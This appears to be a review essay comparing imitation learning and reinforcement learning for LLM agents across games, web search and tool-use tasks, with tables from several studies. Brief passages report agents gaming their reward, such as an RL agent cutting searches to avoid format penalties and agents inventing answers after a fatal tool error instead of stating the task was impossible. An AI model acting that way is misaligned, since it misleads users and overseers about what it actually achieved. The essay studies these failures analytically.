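| Vicuna 13B, untrained | 18 | 22 |
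| Vicuna 13B, cloned from all games | 21 | 22 |
| Vicuna 13B, cloned from won games | 25 | 23 |
| Vicuna 13B, cloned from won games, then RL | 27 | 26 |

Copying helped the weaker student most. For things, the choice of games to copy also mattered. Dropping the games the teacher lost raised the 7B model's success rate from 13% to 23%, even though the teacher had lost most of its games, which left the student far fewer to learn from. For celebrities, the choice made no difference, and the 13B model gained almost nothing from copying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each celebrity needs a more specific line of questioning, which is harder to imitate superficially.

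RL added one to three points on both kinds of target. With 30 targets in each test, three points is about one extra target, so the gain on celebrities is weak evidence of transfer. RL mainly made the models more reliable on targets they could already guess sometimes, while cloning was better at adding new ones. For example, the cloned 13B model often identified a Post-it note and a VR headset, which neither its teacher nor the untrained model did well on.

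The researchers also tested the final guess separately from the questions before it, but only for models that had not been fine-tuned. They replayed the last turn of finished games with a different player and scored each win as 1, minus 0.02 for every turn after the fifth. GPT-4 averaged 0.26 on things. When Vicuna 7B made the last guess in GPT-4's games, the average fell to 0.10. When GPT-4 made the last guess in Vicuna's games, the average rose only from 0.07 to 0.08. Vicuna was evidently weak at both asking questions and making the final guess. Nobody repeated the swap after fine-tuning to see which of these skills had improved.

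### Playpen: seven games for training, seven for testing

Guessing a celebrity is still the same game as guessing a thing. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, tested transfer to games with different rules. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, the small model from AR-Bench, on these seven:

- Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it.
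- Privateshared, in which a player answers questions for a form and keeps track of what the questioner already knows.
- Imagegame, in which one player describes a grid of characters and the other redraws it.
- Reference game, in which a description has to pick out one grid from three.
- Wordle, in which the player has six tries at a five-letter word and learns after each try which letters are right and which are misplaced.
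- Wordle with a clue to the word's meaning.
- Wordle with a second player who comments on each guess.

The held-out games were Codenames, a text adventure, a picture-comparison game called MatchIt, a guessing game called GuessWhat, and three games about exploring a map.

A program stops a game as soon as a player breaks a rule, for example by answering in the wrong format. The score is the percentage of games played without breaking a rule, multiplied by the average quality of those games, which usually depends on whether the player succeeded. A model can therefore raise its score by breaking fewer rules, without playing any better.

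For SFT, Horst and colleagues collected 2,077 successful games by many models and split them into 7,079 examples. DPO continued from the SFT model and used pairs of successful and unsuccessful transcripts that began from the same position. For GRPO, Llama itself played each of 686 starting positions eight times per pass, and the reward roughly followed each game's quality score. GPT-4o-mini played the other role in games that needed a second player.

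| Model | Trained games: score | Valid (%) | Quality | New games: score | Valid (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 19.4 | 58.5 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| 8B, SFT | 40.1 | 70.5 | 56.9 | 22.5 | 50.6 | 44.6 |
| 8B, SFT then DPO | 32.3 | 63.5 | 50.9 | 19.5 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| 8B, GRPO | 24.9 | 57.6 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 67.4 | 50.3 |
| 8B, SFT then GRPO | 24.3 | 63.2 | 38.4 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
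| 70B, untrained | 37.2 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 47.4 | 82.3 | 57.6 |
| 70B, SFT | 53.6 | 81.6 | 65.7 | 54.4 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| 70B, SFT then DPO | 36.9 | 52.4 | 70.4 | 45.5 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The DPO rows show results from training on pairs of whole dialogues. When trained on pairs of single turns instead, the 8B model also scored lower than with SFT on the trained games and lower than the untrained model on the new ones.

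SFT doubled the 8B model's score on new instances of the trained games but slightly lowered it on unseen games. GRPO raised the score slightly on the trained games and much more on the unseen games. Horst and colleagues conclude that only GRPO learned something general, and they link SFT's result to a wider claim that SFT overfits its training data. The results for individual games support a narrower conclusion.

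### What improved in each game

SFT improved quality scores most in Privateshared, from 23 to 97 out of 100, and in Imagegame, from 55 to 94. Players do well in both games by carefully handling information already in the dialogue.

Wordle is the game most similar to the number game, because a good player has to use each reply to eliminate words. SFT raised the share of valid Wordle games from 37% to 57%, but the average quality score rose only from 0 to 1.2 out of 100. The percentages fit a test of 30 games, so the 17 valid ones scored about 20 points in total, probably from a single slow win. The fine-tuned model had learned to enter valid guesses but still almost never found the word.

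This repeats the AR-Bench pattern, but a poor teacher is a less convincing explanation here because all 1,038 training examples for plain Wordle came from games the player had won. The fine-tuned model did much better when given a clue to the word's meaning, averaging 71 for quality in the 23% of games it played validly. A clue can let a player recognise the word with little or no elimination.

GRPO did no better at plain Wordle, where quality stayed at zero. The reward was 1 for finding the word and 0 otherwise. The untrained model practically never found it, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from.

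Almost all of GRPO's gain on the trained games comes from one game of Wordle with a critic. The untrained model played two of those games validly, with an average quality of 50. After GRPO it played only one validly, but that game got full marks, so the average rose to 100. If the average had stayed at 50, the overall score would have been about 20.1, compared with 19.4 before training.

The gain on unseen games is more solid, but about two thirds of it comes from valid play. The largest change was in a map game that requires the player to write out the map as structured data at every step. The share of valid games there rose from 20% to 78%. In the text adventure it rose from 36% to 56%, largely because the model hit the turn limit about a quarter as often. Quality improved in some games too, from 34 to 45 in the adventure and from 16 to 31 in Codenames. (The figures for individual games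 imply an overall score of about 31, a little below the 33.9 in the main results.)

GuessWhat is the unseen game most like Twenty Questions. The player sees eight words and may ask up to seven yes-or-no questions before making one guess. In one game, the untrained model had to find "catfish" in a list of fish. Its first question, whether the fish lived in fresh water, ruled out at least half the list. Two more well-chosen questions would have been enough, but it asked five.

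On this game, the methods ranked in the opposite order. SFT raised quality from 12 to 31 and barely changed the share of valid games. GRPO alone lowered quality from 12 to 10 and the share of valid games from 90% to 80%. Applying GRPO to the SFT model also lowered its quality to 10. This is only one game, but imitating other kinds of dialogue seems to have helped the small model with a questioning game it hadn't been trained on.

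SFT raised the 70B model's score on unseen games by seven points, with gains in both valid play and quality, so it doesn't always harm transfer. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO at that size, so the two methods can't be compared there. The 8B model's two-point drop may be noise, because some models' scores changed by up to five points between types of graphics processor. The researchers therefore used one type for all the final tests.

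### Side effects on other skills

SFT made the 8B model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions about its form, fell from 77% to 67%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, fell from 43% to 13%.

The second figure may mostly reflect a formatting problem rather than a loss of knowledge. A variant of SFT that began with 400 short instruction exercises scored 1.7%, far below blind guessing, so most of its answers must have been in a form that the test didn't recognise. Reasoning held up better. Accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical deduction, slipped from 32% to 31%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it rose from 40% to 47%.

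GRPO changed scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard by about a point or less. However, SFT used a learning rate 200 times as high and adjusted more parts of the network, while GRPO penalized drift from the original model. Some of the difference in side effects may therefore come from how far each run moved the model rather than from imitation itself.

### From logic puzzles to Clue

In *How Clued Up Are LLMs?*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from written puzzles to an interactive game. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on 50 Mind Benders, which are logic puzzles for schoolchildren. In one, the solver uses five clues to match four children with their surnames and their places in a science fair. The training examples included step-by-step solutions, so they contained the reasoning that AR-Bench's data lacked.

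The models then played a text version of the board game Clue. The solution is one of six suspects, one of six weapons and one of nine rooms, which makes 324 combinations. Six players hold the other 18 cards, three each. On each turn a player suggests a combination, and the next player who holds any of those cards must show one privately. The rest learn only that this player holds at least one of the three. A correct accusation wins, and a wrong one eliminates the accuser. The program listed the cards still possible for each player, so it did part of the belief tracking for the models.

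The agents solved 4 of the 18 games, all among the six without fine-tuned players. They solved none of the other twelve, each of which had one fine-tuned copy of each model and four untrained players.

This is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it seems, because the untrained players in those twelve games made no correct final accusations either. All 48 of theirs were wrong, compared with 4 correct out of 36 in the first six games. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that the fine-tuned players changed the flow of information for everyone, but some other difference between the two batches of games could also be responsible.

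Eighteen games are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. In the first batch, each player had about an 11% chance of solving a game. A fine-tuned player with the same ability would go twelve games without a win about a quarter of the time.

Counting correct cards gives more data but no clearer answer. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.58 correct cards out of three, and the untrained copies in the same games averaged 0.88. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the individual game scores, is about 0.27, nearly as large as the difference. A player who held one card of each kind and guessed at random among the rest would average 0.53, so neither the fine-tuned model nor the untrained copies did well.

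The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini made more correct deductions per game than the version without fine-tuning (13.1 against 10.1), but also slightly more wrong ones (3.0 against 2.7). A single wrong deduction can rule out a card that belongs to the solution, so extra correct deductions don't guarantee a better accusation. The fine-tuned model also broke the reply format 4.8 times per game, up from 0.3. Gemini made fewer deductions and fewer format errors after fine-tuning.

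It isn't clear that the models had learned to solve the puzzles. Ansell and Toney-Wails report accuracies of 82% and 87% on ten validation puzzles, but the share of ten puzzles solved would be a multiple of 10%. The figures probably measure how many tokens the model predicted correctly, and much of a worked solution is predictable wording. If fine-tuning didn't improve the models' puzzle-solving, they had no new skill to transfer.

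### PAPRIKA: practice on ten kinds of task

Transfer looks more promising in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called PAPRIKA. The paper covers ten kinds of task: Twenty Questions, guessing a city, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, murder mysteries, customer service, working out the rule behind a changing row of cells, and finding which of several buttons gives a reward most often.

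Llama-3.1-8B attempted each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, with settings that made its play more varied. Tajwar and colleagues kept 17,181 transcripts of successful attempts for SFT. They then built 5,260 pairs, each matching the quickest win on a task with a slower or failed attempt. They trained on the pairs with the DPO and SFT losses combined, because DPO alone can make the preferred transcript less likely too, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the games with fixed rules, the model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

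Training on all ten kinds of task raised the success rate on each, by a relative average of 47%. To test transfer, the researchers trained on nine kinds and tested on the tenth. When they left the button task out of training, success at picking the best of five buttons after 20 presses rose from 42% to 62%. Transfer to other tasks varied and was minimal for Mastermind. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed, with MMLU-Pro moving from 46.7% to 46.2% and IFEval from 84.4% to 85.4%.

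These success rates also depend on correct formatting as well as good play. In the games with fixed rules, one badly formatted reply counts as a failure, and a button game requires 21 correctly formatted replies, so some of the 20-point gain could come from better formatting. The model trained on all ten kinds also needed fewer turns, which is some separate evidence of better play. In Twenty Questions it went straight from mathematics to types of mathematical concept, while the untrained model asked whether a "concept" was a rock or mineral.

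### Variety, selection and whose transcripts

| Study | Training tasks | Who produced the transcripts | Selection | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One game, two kinds of target | GPT-3.5 | All games, or wins only | No test on another game |
| Horst and colleagues (SFT) | Seven games, three of them Wordle | Many other models | Wins only | Small fall at 8B, gain at 70B |
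| Ansell and Toney-Wails | One kind of puzzle | A puzzle publisher | Correct solutions | No reliable gain |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Nine kinds of task, with the tenth held out | The model itself | Wins, then better against worse attempts | Gains, but minimal for Mastermind |

PAPRIKA's more varied training tasks are a plausible reason for its better transfer. A habit that suits only one game, such as always replying with a five-letter word, lowers the loss on that game but not on the others. With more kinds of task in the data, a model gains more from habits that work in all of them. Playpen's training set was less varied than its seven games suggest, because the three versions of Wordle supplied over 40% of the examples. Tajwar and colleagues expect more kinds of task to improve transfer further, but they didn't test this by varying the number.

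Keeping only successful games removes many bad games, but some of those that remain still contain bad moves. Horst and colleagues found that in about 53% of the successful games in their older transcripts of the reference game, the player simply repeated a sample description from the instructions, "Filled as T", although none of the grids looked like a T. The partner was choosing among three grids and would be right a third of the time by guessing, so many games with useless descriptions counted as successes. Horst and colleagues replaced these data before the final training.

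A success filter also can't correct an imbalance in the transcripts. Privateshared includes questions about whether the player has already shared a piece of information, and the right answer was usually "no". An early SFT model learned to answer "no" nearly every time, until the researchers regrouped the questions.

PAPRIKA's pairs also use the worse attempts, which a filter would discard. Training on the pairs improved on SFT alone in the four kinds of task where Tajwar and colleagues compared the two stages. But those tasks were from the training set, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced the transfer. In Playpen, the 8B model did worse after training on pairs than after SFT alone. Playpen's transcripts came mostly from other models, and its loss lacked the SFT term that PAPRIKA added, so either difference could explain the opposite result.

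The source of the transcripts may also matter for side effects. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own phrasing, so training on transcripts of its own wins mostly changes how often it makes certain moves. Training on another model's transcripts also teaches it unfamiliar wording and formats. This would help explain why PAPRIKA left general skills intact and Playpen's SFT did not, although PAPRIKA's SFT also used a much lower learning rate.

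Tajwar and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, a stronger model. It got worse at every kind of task, so long dialogues from a good model are evidently not enough. But these conversations also differed in content from the game dialogues, since few people talk to a chatbot in order to be questioned, and the researchers suspect that the training may have damaged the model more generally. None of these studies ran a cleaner test, which would train one copy of the model on its own wins and another on a stronger model's wins at the same games.

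The weak transfer to Mastermind is the result most relevant to the number game. PAPRIKA's version uses a four-digit code, in which digits may repeat, and gives the same two kinds of feedback as Bulls and Cows. When Tajwar and colleagues left Mastermind out of the training data, the data still included Wordle, which requires a similar process of elimination, and the transcripts still contained written reasoning.

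The untrained model solved 39% of the training codes at least once in 100 attempts at each, compared with about 11% for blind guessing, so it had some ability to build on. Practice on Mastermind raised its success rate. Practice on nine other kinds of task made it much better at choosing buttons but did little to help it work out a code.

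## Search and tool-using agents: copied steps when one answer depends on another

In Mastermind and Twenty Questions, every turn requires both asking and deducing, so it is hard to tell which step a model trained on example dialogues gets wrong. Search tasks separate the steps better. Some questions require two facts that an agent can look up in either order, while others require it to find one fact before it can search for the next.

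### Two look-ups, separate or chained

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared the two types using HotPotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. A comparison question might ask which of two named films is older, so the agent can search for both straight away. A bridge question might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up their nationality.

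Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. Each search returned the paragraph that best matched the query's words. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions, 100 of each type. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested both models on 100 new questions of each type.

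Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to T searches. They ran 64 attempts per question and calculated it from c, the number of correct ones:

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(64 − c, k) / C(64, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the 64 are all wrong. If 2 of the 64 are correct, the score is 3% for one attempt, 12% for four and 100% for 64. The score at low k therefore measures reliability, while the score at k = 64 counts every question the model solved at least once. The table shows the results with up to five searches.

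| Model | Comparison, 1 attempt | Comparison, 64 attempts | Bridge, 1 attempt | Bridge, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% | 82% | 36.3% | 77% |
| SFT | 39.8% | 85% | 27.4% | 73% |
| RL | 27.8% | 86% | 33.5% | 81% |

On comparison questions, SFT clearly beat RL with one attempt and nearly matched it over 64. On bridge questions, SFT did worse than no training. RL solved nine bridge questions that SFT never solved, and SFT solved one that RL never solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

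Zhai and colleagues also conclude that RL expanded what the model could do, but the evidence for this is weaker. The RL-trained model solved five bridge questions that the untrained model never solved, and failed one that the untrained model did solve. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A version saved 150 steps before the end of RL training solved 78 questions, one more than the untrained model.

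Some of SFT's gain on comparison questions probably came from learning to stop and answer. The untrained model scored 31.6% when allowed two searches but 18.6% when allowed five, presumably because it kept searching. With no searches, the SFT model scored 26.7%, against 1.5% for the untrained one. Many comparison questions have only two possible answers, so a model that names one in the right form will often be correct by luck.

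The bridge questions also depended less on a second search than their name suggests. The untrained model scored 30.7% per attempt when allowed only one search and 36.3% when allowed five. The SFT model, whose demonstrations had always used two searches, depended more on the second, scoring 14.6% with one and 27.4% with five.

### What the bridge demonstrations left out

Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the training method because both models trained on the same questions. But their training data also differed. The SFT model made three passes over 200 demonstrations in about 12 minutes, while the RL model learned from 16,000 of its own attempts over about 55 hours.

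The demonstrations also showed unusually little reasoning. The researchers built them from a template, using HotPotQA's list of the paragraphs that contain the evidence. Every query was the exact title of the right paragraph. Between the two searches for a bridge question, the template stated that the first paragraph showed a particular name to be relevant. A student can learn from this that a name comes next, but not how to choose it from the other names in the paragraph. Comparison questions usually contain the names already, so the template leaves out much less for them.

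Every demonstrated search also succeeded, so the student had no examples of recovering from a bad result. Retrieving a wrong paragraph affects only one of the two look-ups on a comparison question, but on a bridge question it can leave the agent with no name to search for next.

SFT made the model's searches more uniform. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the SFT model averaged 14.7 different sequences of queries, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 45.5 for the RL model. This reduced the benefit of trying many times, but it doesn't explain why the SFT model was also worse with a single attempt. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because on 100 maths problems without search, the SFT model solved 89 at least once and the untrained model solved 84.

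To see what RL had changed, the researchers examined the five bridge questions that the RL model solved and the untrained model did not. The untrained model had found the right first paragraph but then rephrased the original question, made the next query too specific or picked the wrong name. The RL model copied the right name into its next search. This suggests that RL improved the use of the first result, but five questions are few, and a larger test was inconclusive. In that test, one model answered using another's searches, and all four pairings of the untrained and RL models scored between 13.0% and 14.8%. The SFT model was not tested this way, so it is unclear whether it searched badly on bridge questions or misread what it found.

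### From one question to sixteen

A bridge question has one dependent step. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) created much longer chains by combining up to 16 questions into one task. After each search, their agent in effect tracks its beliefs by writing a new summary of what it knows and still needs, and the program deletes the older text. The questions are independent, but each summary depends on the previous one. If the agent leaves a fact out of a summary, it has to search for it again.

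The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the SFT version to imitate transcripts that GPT-4o had produced in this format, with one, two or three questions per task. They trained the RL version with PPO, using only tasks with two questions, and gave it one point for each correct answer. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task and, in brackets, the share of questions answered correctly.

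| Questions in the task | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 (30%) | 0.410 (41%) |
| 2 | 0.433 (22%) | 0.709 (35%) |
| 3 | 0.648 (22%) | 0.976 (33%) |
| 4 | 0.626 (16%) | 1.120 (28%) |
| 6 | 0.088 (1.5%) | 1.630 (27%) |
| 8 | 0.027 (0.3%) | 1.870 (23%) |
| 16 | 0.000 (0%) | 1.900 (12%) |

RL's total keeps rising, although it hardly changes between 8 and 16 questions. SFT's total peaks at three questions, the maximum in its training data, and then falls to zero.

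The scoring rule could account for much of that collapse. The agent has to give all its answers in one list, separated by semicolons. If the list has the wrong number of answers or a formatting tag is missing, the whole task scores zero. A model that had only copied lists of one to three answers could therefore find several correct answers and get no credit. The turn limit also changed at the point where the collapse began. Tasks with up to four questions allowed 6 turns, and longer ones allowed 20. Each search result started with a reminder of the turns left, so on the longer tasks the SFT model saw turn counts that had probably never appeared in its training.

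The RL model handled the same changes, so it had learned something more flexible. But RL does not guarantee this flexibility. Search-R1, which other researchers had trained with RL on single questions, averaged 0.45 correct answers on pairs of questions and 0.009 on sets of 16. DeepResearcher, another RL-trained agent, fell from 0.54 to 0.07. Neither agent had been trained on combined questions or had learned to replace its history with a summary.

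During MEM1's RL training, the agent got better at following the required format before it got better at the task. Around step 150, it searched less while its reward rose, apparently because fewer searches gave it fewer chances to break the format. After about step 200, it began searching more again, and the reward rose faster. When the researchers added a penalty for format errors, the agent learned sooner but finally scored 0.466 on pairs, compared with 0.709 without the penalty.

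### When a tool returns an error

In these tasks the search tool always worked, even if its results were sometimes unhelpful. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when tools fail or change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either SFT or GRPO in a simulated environment for looking up places and doing calculations. Both versions became nearly perfect at the tasks as long as the environment stayed the same.

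Lv and colleagues then made a necessary tool return a fatal error with no alternative available, so the only correct response was to say that the task could not be done. Both agents usually answered anyway. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the SFT agent treated the error message as an ordinary result and never mentioned it. The RL agent said the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer.

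Their training explains both responses fairly well. In the SFT demonstrations, every result showed that the previous action had worked. The RL agent had seen basic error codes during practice, but every practice problem had a solution. Because the reward depended on giving the right answer, the agent could sometimes earn it by guessing but never by refusing to answer.

The difference mattered more when an error message named a replacement tool. The RL agent generally switched, while the SFT agent often carried on as if the old tool had worked. When the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to be used, both agents tended to follow the old order, even though the new instructions stated that the first tool now needed the second tool's output. RL had made the model more responsive to tool outputs but had not made it work out the order of steps afresh.

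Better demonstrations fixed much of the SFT agent's trouble. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the training data with altered demonstrations. Some had a changed tool followed by a correction, some had a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some had reworded tool names and descriptions. The table shows results after 800 training steps, with accuracy given as the change in percentage points from the familiar environment.

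| Demonstrations | Tool replaced | Tool order reversed | Correct refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With corrections | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With refusals | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The untrained model refused correctly 12.2% of the time, so ordinary SFT had removed a weak existing ability. Demonstrating refusals brought refusal almost to 100% but did little for replaced tools, while demonstrating corrections helped with replaced tools but did little for refusal. The student mostly learned to handle the kinds of trouble it had seen. Training on reworded tools was an exception, because it also helped with a reversed order that no demonstration contained. The rewording may have made the model use the instructions instead of relying on familiar names.

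### How one mistake leads to others

Robotics researchers had a general explanation for such failures long before language models became agents. One wrong move can take a student outside the situations its teacher demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the student disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the situations that the teacher reaches, then

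J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

For a student that makes mistakes 1% of the time, the table compares a task in which each mistake spoils one step with a task in which everything after the first mistake goes wrong.

| Steps | Chance of at least one slip | Expected bad steps, with recovery | Expected bad steps, without recovery | Bound on the extra cost, T²ε |
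|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 40 | 33.1% | 0.4 | 7.23 | 16 |

If the agent cannot recover from a slip, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the expected penalty. If only the final answer counts, however, a ruined attempt has a penalty of 1 regardless of length. The expected penalty is then at most the chance of a slip, which grows no faster than the number of steps. The search and tool tasks above are scored on final answers, so the quadratic growth does not directly apply to them.

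The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student first learns by ordinary cloning, then attempts the task. The teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the move the teacher would have made. The researchers add these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrain the student on everything and repeat. The student gradually gets demonstrations of how to recover from its own mistakes.

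Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the extra penalty is at most about uTε. ε measures how closely the best available student can match the teacher on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong move can add to the penalty if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the penalty grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the penalty can again grow with the square of T.

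DAgger would suit the number game because a short program like Larmouth's can calculate a good next guess from any history, even one full of a student's mistakes, and because a single inconsistent guess usually does little harm.

### When cloning avoids the squared penalty

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the squared penalty is not inevitable, even without DAgger. They analysed cloning with the same kind of loss that SFT uses. For a teacher that always makes the same move in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

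reward lost by the student ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated transcripts, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn. The number of steps does not appear. With R = 1, a million possible policies, a thousand transcripts and δ = 5%, the student's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the teacher's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the loss grows in proportion to length but not to its square.

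The proof uses whole transcripts instead of single moves. The student and the teacher face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is playing. Training on the teacher's transcripts reduces that chance directly.

This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. When one network chooses every move, as in a language model, a longer transcript also contains more examples to learn from. If doubling the transcript length halves the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is about 9.5%, almost the same as in 10 steps at the 1% rate. If each step had its own policy, this advantage would disappear and DAgger could help again.

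The guarantee has conditions that language agents often fail to meet. The student must be able to represent the teacher's policy, and a small model may not be. GPT-4o and similar teachers also generate text partly at random. For random teachers, Foster and colleagues prove that the student needs more data, and in the worst case the squared dependence on length returns when every step earns a reward. The bound also compares student and teacher only on the kind of task demonstrated, so it doesn't cover tasks that are longer than any in training or that contain a new kind of error.

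### How much of the failure this explains

Accumulated errors only partly explain these cases. The demonstrations for comparison and bridge questions had the same number of searches, yet SFT helped with one type and hurt with the other, so length can't explain the difference. Dependence between the steps can explain it, because a bad first search does more harm when the next query depends on its result. The lack of reasoning in the template explains it equally well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

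In MEM1, the SFT model's accuracy falls too suddenly for a steady build-up of mistakes to explain. From three questions to four, the share answered correctly fell by a little over a quarter. Had it kept falling at that rate, the model would have averaged about 0.49 correct answers on six questions, but it averaged 0.088. A rejected answer list or an unfamiliar turn limit would produce such a sharp drop.

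The tool-error results closely match half of the theory. The SFT agent went wrong in situations missing from its demonstrations, and adding such situations helped, much as one would expect from DAgger. But the agent failed at the first error message, before mistakes could accumulate. The researchers also based the altered demonstrations on their own idea of what might go wrong, rather than on situations the agent had reached itself.

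For number guessing, the theory probably explains even less. AR-Bench's teacher rarely won, so even a student that never deviated from the teacher's play would have lost nearly every game. The detective results look more like drift, since the fine-tuned 8B model's questions became worse than the untrained model's only in the later rounds.

### When RL needs demonstrations first

RL also has trouble with long tasks, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *InfoAgent* by using imitation before RL. Their agent searches the web and opens pages to answer questions that took o3, then a leading OpenAI reasoning model, an average of about 20 tool calls. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 14,000 of o3's successful transcripts and then applied GRPO. Because o3's own reasoning was hidden, they had o3 write short explanations to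 go between the steps.

The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, and on two Chinese search tests. The last two rows come from a separate comparison in which the model trained with both methods scored lower than the final InfoAgent.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1.0% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| SFT only | 4.7% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
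| SFT then RL (final InfoAgent) | 15.3% | 29.2% | 40.4% |
| RL only (separate comparison) | 3.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% |
| SFT then RL (separate comparison) | 10.0% | 18.7% | 35.3% |

On BrowseComp, RL without demonstrations achieved little. The agent made about 10 tool calls per question, compared with 34 for the version first trained to copy o3, and it repeated queries more often. But on Xbench-DS, RL alone came within two points of the combined method, so demonstrations mattered less there.

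The choice of practice questions may also have put RL alone at a disadvantage. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues selected questions that the fine-tuned model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The untrained model would have solved many of them much less often. If it solved a question 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a GRPO group would fail about two thirds of the time. Starting with easier questions might have narrowed the gap.

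The model also copied how long o3 kept going. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned one model on transcripts with fewer than 10 tool calls and another on longer ones. On BrowseComp, the first made about 9 calls and scored 2.8%, while the second made about 37 and scored 7.1%. The second model also ran out of room for text on 80% of the questions, often before it could finish.

MEM1 reports the opposite ranking, with RL from the original model beating RL from a fine-tuned one. Its training tasks were pairs of ordinary questions, with a point for each correct answer, so the original model could earn some reward without fine-tuning. It would have far fewer chances to do so on questions that need 20 tool calls. For those questions, first fine-tuning the model to imitate a good searcher, even imperfectly, gives RL more successes to reinforce.

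## Card and navigation tasks with changed rules: is the method or the data at fault?

When a tool environment reversed the order of two tools, agents trained with SFT and agents trained with RL both tended to follow the old order. A cleaner test of whether a model has learned a procedure or a habit is to change one rule and state the new rule in the prompt. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game and a navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Their title has become a common summary of how the two methods differ, but in several later papers, researchers attribute the difference to the training data instead.

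### The same hand under two rules

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to make 24 from their values, using each card exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt includes the rule each time.

Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6.

| King counts as | A solution | Result of reusing the other rule's solution |
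|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 | (10 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 15 |
| 13 | (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 | 3 × 13 − 6 × 1 = 33 |

The player has to read the king's new value and then find a new formula, and a model can fail at either step. Chu and colleagues print one failed attempt in which the model correctly reads the king as 13 but answers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which makes 34. Their sample prompt for the new rule also contradicts itself, because its description of the answer format still lists picture cards as 10. If the real test prompts had the same mistake, it may have lowered all the scores.

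In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through New York one move at a time. It names turns by compass direction ("north", "southeast") during training and by relative direction ("left", "slightly right") in the test. One sample direction, "Turn right to face north", contains the correct answer under both rules. If the test directions have the same form, the change requires little spatial reasoning, because the model only has to choose from the new list of moves in the prompt.

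The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, with SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. The card scores count hands solved within a limited number of attempts, and the navigation scores count correct moves.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
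|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
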